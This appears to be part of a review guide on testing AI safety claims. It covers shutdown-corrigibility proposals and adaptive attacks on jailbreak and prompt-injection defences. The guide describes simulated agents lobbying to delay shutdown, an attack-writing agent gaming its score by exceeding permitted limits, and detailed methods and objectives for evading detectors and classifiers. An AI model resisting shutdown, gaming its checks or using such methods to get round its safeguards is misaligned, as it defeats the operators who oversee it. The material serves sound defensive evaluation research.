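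*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) takes a different approach, related to the training method that Cullen and colleagues tested on grids. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible course of the agent's life, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it also meets some other conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves like a person who is certain they cannot change the date of their death.

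Hudson objects that very unlikely events can then dominate the agent's choices. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to an early and a late shutdown. Ordinary work is worth 5 in either case. A reckless plan is worth 4 if shutdown comes early and 100 if it comes late, but it alarms the operators so much that the chance of a late shutdown is one in a million. The agent scores ordinary work at 5 and the reckless plan at 52, although the plan's true expected value is about 4.0001. Hudson argues that this can greatly reduce performance or even cause incorrigible behaviour.

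Thornley accepts that these agents will sometimes be reckless, but replies that a reckless agent still allows its operators to shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike whatever it did. This is a good answer if the agent steals money, but a poor one if its first reckless act is irreversible. Thornley also concedes that the agent may manage the news, like the agent that builds a mechanical arm to press its button, and that it may resist shutdown if it treats surviving as evidence of its own power. Thornley argues that this resistance would probably fail, because surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting.

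Hudson's objection is about whether ignoring the chance of each length is a good enough substitute for the behaviour people want. Checking the proof cannot resolve this, because the objection does not affect Thornley's derivation.

### A proof that exposes its own assumptions

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. Designers would put the off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could get through. For example, visiting a particular web page could trigger shutdown, so an AI that gained unrestricted internet access would use that access to switch itself off. A second, much stronger barrier would surround the first.

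Conitzer then gives an informal proof that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous set of capabilities, four assumptions hold:

- Some lower level of capability is enough to get through the inner barrier.
- Developers build and test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately breaks through the barrier and presses the button.
- Developers then stop making stronger systems.

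The one-sentence proof is that any dangerous AI would have had a weaker predecessor that shut itself down, and the developers would have stopped there. The conclusion plainly follows from the assumptions, so a reviewer can spend all the available time checking them. The first requires designers to foresee every dangerous capability. The second fails if capabilities jump. The third is that training has given the AI the intended goal, but Conitzer notes that an AI trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown to finish its other work. The fourth depends on people with a lot of money at stake choosing to stop, and they may prefer to strengthen the barrier and try again.

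Even if each of the four assumptions independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%. Conitzer says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make such a setup foolproof. The theorem is modest, but it is more useful to a reviewer than a longer proof whose conditions are spread across several definitions.

### What a simulation adds

A simulation can reveal consequences of a model that its author didn't think to derive. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) developed the simulator, the mathematical model and the proofs together, using results from each to guide work on the others. The simulated agent runs a car factory. A petrol car is worth 2 to it before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. People press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent influences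 them. The agent can build ten cars in a step, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

The agent doesn't need to learn anything, because it can predict the future perfectly by running a copy of its simulated world. This makes it a good stand-in for the perfect optimiser that a reviewer has to assume. Without a safety layer, it obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press whenever lobbying has any effect. Once one act of lobbying can delay the press by one and a half steps or more, people never press the button during the factory's 25-step lifetime. Nobody programmed the agent to lobby against the button, and testing whether it obeys a press would not have revealed the problem.

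Holtman adds a safety layer and proves that it meets all five requirements from 2015 in a large set of worlds that contain no forces strong enough to break it. The simulator provides a separate check on the algebra, but it has errors of its own. In the first version, rounding sometimes made the button press happen one step later than it would have with exact arithmetic. This error was harmless, though similar to the ones that Jia and Rinard exploited. A simulator also relies on the author's definitions. Holtman's later work describes an agent that provably satisfies every requirement, and so would pass a simulation that checked only those requirements, but is still less corrigible than its designers would want.

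Reviewers can learn more from a simulator by changing its assumptions than by rerunning the author's examples. Holtman does this with a simple alternative to the safety layer that raises the value of an electric car after the button press. At a value of exactly 2, the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. A theorem that assumed a value of 2 would be correct, but the simulation shows that a designer would have little room for error.

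## Attacking trained models and their safeguards

Reviewers cannot derive a language model's behaviour from a formula, so they test a safeguard by searching for inputs that defeat it. If they find none, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. The following procedure helps reviewers tell which is true of a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

1. Reproduce the author's result. Run the author's own attacks on the author's code and model, and check that the success rate matches the published one.
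2. Confirm that the attack beats the undefended model. An attack that fails with the defence switched off can't measure what the defence adds.
3. Give the attacker full knowledge of the design, the code and the thresholds, and the model's weights if the claim covers an attacker who has them.
4. Adapt the attack to the defence. Work out what the defence relies on, and make defeating that part of the attacker's goal.
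5. Raise the budget until results level off. If the last doubling of queries still produced new successes, the next one probably will too.
6. Add skilled humans, who may think of attacks that no program tries.
7. Inspect the successes by hand, because an attack program can learn to fool the judge (the rule or model that decides whether an attack worked) instead of the defence.

### The loop behind adaptive attacks

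Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by running it against the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses them to update how it proposes the next batch. The score should measure partial progress, because if it records only success or failure, the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt and the loop becomes random guessing.

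Gradient methods, which need white-box access, search for input changes that would make a chosen harmful reply more likely. Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the gradient is only a rough guide and the attacker has to test many replacements. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), optimises a suffix of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) using 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all.

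Reinforcement learning can train one language model to attack another. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model makes five attempts per session and receives the target's reply and a score after each. After 32 sessions on each problem, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to make the better attempts more likely.

Search methods improve attacks without changing the attacking model's weights. They keep a pool of past attempts, each scored from 1 to 10 by a second model, then show the attacking model some of these attempts with their scores and ask it for improved versions. Search needs only the target's outputs, so it also works on commercial systems whose weights are secret. Human attackers follow the same process when they try a wording, see how the system responds and revise.

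Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three forms. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares gradient and search attacks directly, on 80 tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email and a bank account. Against a small open model, a search attack succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG, a gradient attack, 24.1%, even though GCG had access to the model's weights. A defence that has withstood only GCG has therefore passed one of the weaker tests.

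Hofer and colleagues also found that more capable attacking models wrote better injections, but that models with safety training sometimes refused to write any. A reviewer should read some of the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, because a low success rate may be due to the attacking model's refusals.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) chose defences of four kinds. Prompting defences add instructions to what the model reads. Spotlighting, for example, puts delimiters around untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and RPO adds optimised text that discourages harmful answers. Training defences, such as StruQ, teach the model to resist known attacks. Filters are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Defences based on secret knowledge run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

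Where possible, the table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attacker plants text in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, and its 2% is the figure its developers reported. A dash means there is no comparable static rate.

| Type | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 30% | 100% |
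| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | – | over 80% |
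| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The figures can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. The figure for Data Sentinel, for instance, is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. They also used only the forms of attack they expected to work best on each defence. They left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because an injection can't succeed against those in most of the chosen scenarios.

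Tests of MELON show why the attacker should know a defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same material, but asks only for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, they must have come from instructions in the material, so MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a search attack that had no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker MELON's paper and code. The attacker quickly found injections that apply only when the agent isn't summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

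The filters, by contrast, failed because many successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure, such as a note that one task has to be finished before another. A filter that blocked such notes would also block a lot of legitimate text. PIGuard had the lowest rate of successful adaptive attacks, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence. If a claim sheet had set a limit on lost usefulness, PIGuard would probably have been rejected before anyone attacked it.

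Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static tests are misleading, partly because developers often design or train a defence against the same known attacks they later use to test it. Surviving an automated attack is necessary but not sufficient for a claim of robustness, and developers shouldn't treat any particular attack as the target. They also warn against relying on automated judges. When they attacked StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defence, so they checked every successful attack by hand. They still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

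### What the undefended model reveals

A static test can make a defence look more effective than it is. AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence would have scored a 0% attack success rate, including one that did nothing. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time, which leaves room to measure an improvement.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-examines a defence called Progent with a useful three-run design: the standard attack without the defence, the standard attack with it, and an adaptive attack with it. A reviewer should add a fourth run, in which a similarly strong attack targets the undefended model. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the remaining resistance comes from the defence and how much from the model.

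With GPT-5 Mini, for instance, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would bring the success rate close to the rate for other models. They may be right, but they didn't test this. These two results are therefore better evidence of partial protection than the paper's overall verdict suggests.

In *AutoDojo* (2026), a reusable benchmark with adaptive attacks, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones when GPT-4o-mini was the agent. This rate ranges from 28% to 71% depending on the agent and the attack, and a better attack could raise any of these figures. Attacks in *AutoDojo* also succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague, so testing only precise requests will make a defence look stronger than it is.

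### Three changes to one attack

Strengthening an attack can take very little work. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to represent harmful content. The original evaluation included a white-box attack on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This attacker can feed the model any numbers, including ones that match no real word. Even so, the attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time on one protected model and 9.6% on the other.

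Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these results suspicious, because unrestricted attacks of this kind had always succeeded in other fields. They kept the original code and judge and made three changes:

- They replaced the optimiser, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size.
- They started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's, which the model had tended to continue.
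- They collected 20 responses in the course of each attack, which gave the attacker more chances.

The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and the third raised both to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning. The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without the defence. They then read a sample of the responses. Of 20 that the judge had counted as failures, three were successes. They found only one response wrongly counted as a success, and the attack had also produced successful responses to the same request.

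Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that attacks on embeddings matter mostly for models with public weights, since users of a commercial chatbot can only enter text. But in 2025 the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues also reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers using ordinary text, so the embedding attack had been a good warning even for people concerned only with text attacks.

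### A detector and its replacement

JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It scores how toxic a prompt appears and how much it resembles a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that an adaptive version of GCG, designed to change both scores, never succeeded against Llama 3 8B. They had neither described the attack in detail nor published its code, so Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat the test and had to design their own.

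The first attacks were aimed at only half of the necessary goal. One suppressed the model's tendency to refuse but ignored the detector, which caught nearly every prompt, so only about 6% succeeded. Another lowered only the jailbreak score. It got past the detector almost immediately, but the model never gave a harmful answer. Lowering only the toxicity score succeeded 50% of the time.

The final attack adds a suffix to a harmful request and chooses the suffix to minimise

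$$-\cos(r, h) + \cos^2(v, t).$$

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. $h$ is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and $r$ is a direction that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. In Derya and Sunar's measurements, harmless requests have a positive cosine with $r$ and harmful ones a negative cosine, so minimising the first term makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one. The second term reduces the agreement between the prompt's toxicity reading, $v$, and the direction $t$ that JBShield treats as toxic. The detector flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so the attack doesn't need to lower the jailbreak score.

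This attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the full system, which is also meant to steer the model back to safe behaviour. Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and repeated the attack each time. The success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness wasn't specific to one calibration.

The percentages leave out requests for which the attack produced no usable suffix. The final attack produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests and broke JBShield on 53.4% of those, or 47 requests. The simpler attack on the toxicity score produced suffixes for 94 and broke JBShield on 50% of those, which is also 47. These results still show that JBShield fails, but they are weak evidence that the final attack is better than the simpler one.

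Derya and Sunar propose Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) as a replacement. It takes 15 measurements of the agreement with $r$, one for each of the last five tokens at three layers of the model, and flags any prompt whose measurements are unusual for both harmless and ordinary harmful requests. RTV caught all 164 prompts that the earlier attack had produced. Because those prompts were only a static test for RTV, Derya and Sunar wrote two new attacks with full knowledge of its measurements, calibration and threshold. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and needed an average of 515 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

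This is much better practice than testing a new defence only on old attacks, but there are several reasons to doubt the 7%. Derya and Sunar stopped each attack after 600 steps, and most attempts used nearly all of them. They point out that successful attempts took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that more steps of the same attack might add little, though a different attack might add more. RTV caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an older method in which a language model rewrites a request in natural language, while JBShield caught 77%. PAIR's designers did not know about RTV, yet PAIR got past it far more often than the attack designed with full knowledge of RTV. When an informed attack on thermometer encoding did worse than an uninformed one, it was a sign that the informed attack was weak, and the same may be true here.

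Derya and Sunar's explanation for RTV's strength is also doubtful. They argue that the attacker has two conflicting aims, because looking harmless requires a positive cosine with $r$ at the layer where refusal is strongest, while suppressing refusal pushes the cosine down. But minimising $-\cos(r, h)$ pushes the cosine up. Consistent with this, the attacks on JBShield raised the cosine of harmful requests from negative to near zero, closer to that of harmless requests. At that layer, the two aims seem to help each other. This doesn't change the measured 7%, but without the conflict there is less reason to expect a better attack to fail.

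Derya and Sunar tested only one model and left attacks on embeddings for later work. Other researchers have already used such attacks to evade similar detectors.

### People against search in 2025

To compare human attackers with automated ones, Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each participant wrote text for an agent to read, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Participants were not told which defences were in place, but they still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

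The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. However, up to several hundred people worked on a scenario, whereas the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than search, and the other two did worse than search. The experiment shows that a large and varied group finds attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical skilled person beats search.

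The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. That satisfies the fifth step of the procedure for this search, but people still broke the scenarios in which it had stalled. A plateau shows only that one method has stopped finding better attacks, so a reviewer should rerun the search from different starting points and try another form of attack before treating the result as final.

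Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers full details of the defences. They advise academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, and to publish the defence in a form others can easily try.

### AI agents as attackers in 2026

In 2026, AI agents took over much of the work of devising attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that write new attack algorithms. The agents received more than 30 published white-box methods, then repeatedly proposed a variation, tested it and used the result to plan the next one. Their best algorithm forced MetaSecAlign to output a chosen word in 100% of cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after conventional tuning. Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, their algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, while the best existing method succeeded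 on 48%.

Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse when they started with only one published method. They developed the algorithm that broke MetaSecAlign by trying to make unrelated models output random strings. Hofer and colleagues found, however, that finished injections optimised on small open models did not work on GPT-5. A reviewer can therefore develop an attack method on a substitute model that is cheap to run, but has to run the method again on the real target.

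*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least survive this kind of automated research. That is a sensible minimum when the reviewer has the defence's weights, since the methods all need gradients. The agents need supervision, however. After running out of real improvements, one began to exceed the permitted suffix length and search for random seeds that happened to score well. This improved its score in development but not on new test cases.

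*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The model practised against several defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks as they improved. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

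Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every one, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the average human success rate with a single attempt and no access to the target. GPT-5.5 did better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

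Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, instead had 16 agents search together in eight teams of two. The agents shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each agent had 20 queries, for a total of 320 per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a session about tutoring. A model that refuses to send out passwords may have recognised the danger without noticing the injection, and a harmless goal rules out that explanation.

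The table shows how often the agents succeeded against three models. The tests ran without the protections Google normally places around its Gemini models.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

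A reviewer who used only the weaker attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. With the stronger attacker, roughly doubling the queries raised the success rate from 13% to 34%, so the rate had not levelled off and the true figure is probably higher. Letting the agents carry successful strategies from one scenario to the next also raised the stronger attacker's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries, from about 65% to 95%. Kurakin and colleagues don't report that test for Gemini 4 Argon.

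These results reverse part of the 2025 finding. For injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the best AI attackers now seem to do better than most people. It is less clear whether they also beat a large group of skilled people, because the 2026 comparisons were easier for AI attackers to win than the 2025 one. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with the average success rate of human attacks, not with the share of scenarios that at least one person could break.

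Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human attacks may be close to exhausted, since fewer than 1% of the attacks from a public competition work on recent Gemini models. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 also resisted every recorded human attack from the 2025 competition. But recorded attacks are a static test, even when people wrote them, because those people were attacking older models and had no chance to adapt to the new ones. None of these papers compares the best agents with a large group of skilled people who attack the same scenarios with full knowledge of a current defence.

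People are also still important where the agents have had less practice. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is always better than humans, who may find kinds of attack that it never tries. They also report that it had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. A reviewer with a limited budget could therefore have agents search for injections first, and have human experts focus on those three areas and on scenarios where the agents have stalled.

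Outside reviewers may not have access to attackers this strong. OpenAI developed GPT-Red for its own use, and most researchers who build adaptive attackers withhold their code or models for fear of misuse. The only reproducible public attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could find broke 2 of 80 scenarios on a Gemini model with its normal protections. A version of their attacker limited to 25 queries broke 6. A reviewer who relies on public tools should report the attacking model and its budget alongside the success rate, because a low rate may reflect weak tools more than a strong defence.

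## Reading the results of an attack

### When every attack fails

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$, and the usual upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly $3/n$.

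Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three models in auto mode. For each model, $3/720$ gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate.

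This bound assumes that the 720 runs are independent, but Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A model that ignores an injection once will probably ignore it again, so a repeat adds less information than a new scenario. If the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is $r$, then $n$ runs in groups of $m$ are equivalent to about $n/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent runs. With $r=0.5$, the 720 runs are equivalent to 131 and the bound is 2.3%. With $r=1$, they are equivalent to 72 and the bound is about 4%. Because no attack succeeded, $r$ can't be estimated from these results, so a cautious reviewer will report 4%.

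Neither bound covers attacks outside the set. The injections were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this was a static test for the newer models and for the classifier. Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode had an attack success rate of 0.00% in this test. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a small, targeted test by an outsider, Johann Rehberger, in which the rate was 60% to 80%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three, three and four successes in sets of five runs. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is well above 4%, so chance can't explain the gap between the two tests, which used different attacks.

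The zero is also weak evidence for the classifier, which had almost nothing to prevent. With no safeguards at all, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was on, so the test is better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer than about Anthropic's. Auto mode did fail in tests where it had more to catch. It missed 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, though human testers missed 86% of them. It also missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted into coding sessions.

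### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. In 2025 the security firm Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 within one, ten and a hundred attempts. The measured rates below are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column shows $1-(1-0.047)^k$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success.

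| Attempts | Measured | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate falls short of the prediction because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose 7.5% of attempts succeed in 63% of the scenarios, and none succeed in the other 37%. The rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't show that 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable. Nobody can calculate the effect of repeated attempts from a single-attempt rate alone. Here the rate after a hundred attempts is more than thirteen times the single-attempt rate, whereas the independence formula would predict near-certain success.

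The hundred attempts were also fairly weak. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan drew them from a public competition, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker who designed new attacks for Opus 4.5 might have done better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* mistakenly attributes the figures for these attempts to a separate test on coding tasks, in which the success rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

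Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. These figures come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 recorded attacks, so they can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.5. After fifteen attempts, the success rate against most models from other companies was between 24% and 53%, so the benchmark isn't trivially easy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable 5.1 in November.

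Success rates can also change when the model doesn't. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's July 2026 rate as 2.0% after fifteen attempts. The September figure was 4.8%. Between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and started running the test with its blocking classifiers on.

### Attempts or scenarios

Another test in Anthropic's September report shows how much a result depends on what the percentage measures. Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan, makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained it on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then trained a stronger version for longer. The firm ran both versions against Fable 5.1, with and without Anthropic's probes, which check the material the agent reads for injections.

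| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they stopped all of them in only two scenarios. The share of attempts stopped matters more if a failed attempt alerts the defender, while the number of scenarios protected matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers can rarely practise on their target, and each attempt risks detection. However, an attacker can make a thousand attempts with very little effort by emailing an injection to a thousand inboxes.

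The original attacker's results also confirm that runs of the same scenario are strongly correlated. Nine of the 40 scenarios survived 200 attempts, but if every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of succeeding, a scenario would survive that many only about four times in a billion.

Counting scenarios can show when a comparison rests on very little data. In the Opus 4.5 system card, safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating a computer cut the single-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate after 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The last two rates match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the apparent harm was probably a difference of one scenario. VentureBeat quotes a fall from 78.6% to 57.1% for Opus 4.6 on a similar test, which fits 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. This drop is encouraging, but a difference of three scenarios could easily be chance.

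Even a large sample may not be enough to detect a small difference. Anthropic attacked a browser agent running Opus 4.5 between 2,200 and 3,200 times in each of three conditions. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The standard error of the difference between two such rates, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 0.7 percentage points. The improved safeguards clearly work against these attacks, but the 0.4-point gain from the old ones is too small to distinguish from chance.

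### One round against fifteen

Repeated attempts are more dangerous when the attacker learns from each reply. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, let language models attack other models for up to 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see all the earlier replies, but the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded in the first round 0–1% of the time. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3–19.0% of the time, depending on the defending model.

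A single-round test would therefore have missed nearly all of the successful attacks. It is less clear how many of them came from learning. If 1% of first attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 15 independent attempts and learns nothing would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is within the measured range. To separate the effect of learning from that of repeated attempts, a reviewer can give a second attacker 15 attempts but hide the replies.

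Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone, so using a single attacker also makes a defence look stronger than it is. Overall averages hide differences between scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals are wide (36–80% and 1–30%) but don't overlap. Still, with 21 scenarios to choose from, a gap this large may be partly luck, so the scenario needs a rerun. The models' rankings agreed only weakly across scenarios, with a score of 0.21, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

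### When the judge is wrong

Errors by the judge matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks really succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 2.9\%,$$

which is nearly three times the true rate. If 80% of attacks succeed, the same judge gives 72.4%, an underestimate. A reviewer who knows the judge's two error rates can correct for them. If $s$ is the share of successes the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures it miscounts, the true rate is the measured rate minus $f$, divided by $s-f$.

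The more times an attack is tried, the more likely the judge is to record a false success. If each scenario gets 200 attempts, a judge that mistakes 1% of failures for successes will record at least one success in 87% of unbreakable scenarios. For one browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a smaller model as the judge and found that it missed almost no successes but sometimes counted a failure as a success. Anthropic reasonably calls the result a conservative estimate of robustness, but the same bias could distort a comparison between two good defences, because most of the "successes" against both might be false.

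Attackers that optimise against a judge, like the one that attacked StruQ, make it err more often. Besides checking the recorded successes by hand, a reviewer should read a random sample of the recorded failures. By the $3/n$ rule, finding no missed successes in a sample of 300 still allows for up to 1% of the recorded failures to be successes, which would be 100 attacks in a test with 10,000 recorded failures. If the attack aims to make the agent take an action, such as sending an email, a simple program can check whether the agent did it, which leaves much less room for error.

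### Harmless requests refused

A filter can lower its attack success rate by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it will block 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. More than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, even though both error rates seem low.

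The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two text filters, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones and harmless ones that sound dangerous. These are the numbers blocked out of 100, calculated from the differences they report.

| Filter | Harmful | Ordinary harmless | Harmless but dangerous-sounding |
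|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 |

WildGuard looks better in the first column but much worse in the other two, and a chemistry teacher or a security engineer would find it close to unusable.

A count of blocked actions is useful only if somebody checks what the filter blocked. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode says that about 10% of one customer's sessions include a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". The count would be the same whether those denials prevented disasters or interrupted ordinary tasks.

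### The guardrail's own share

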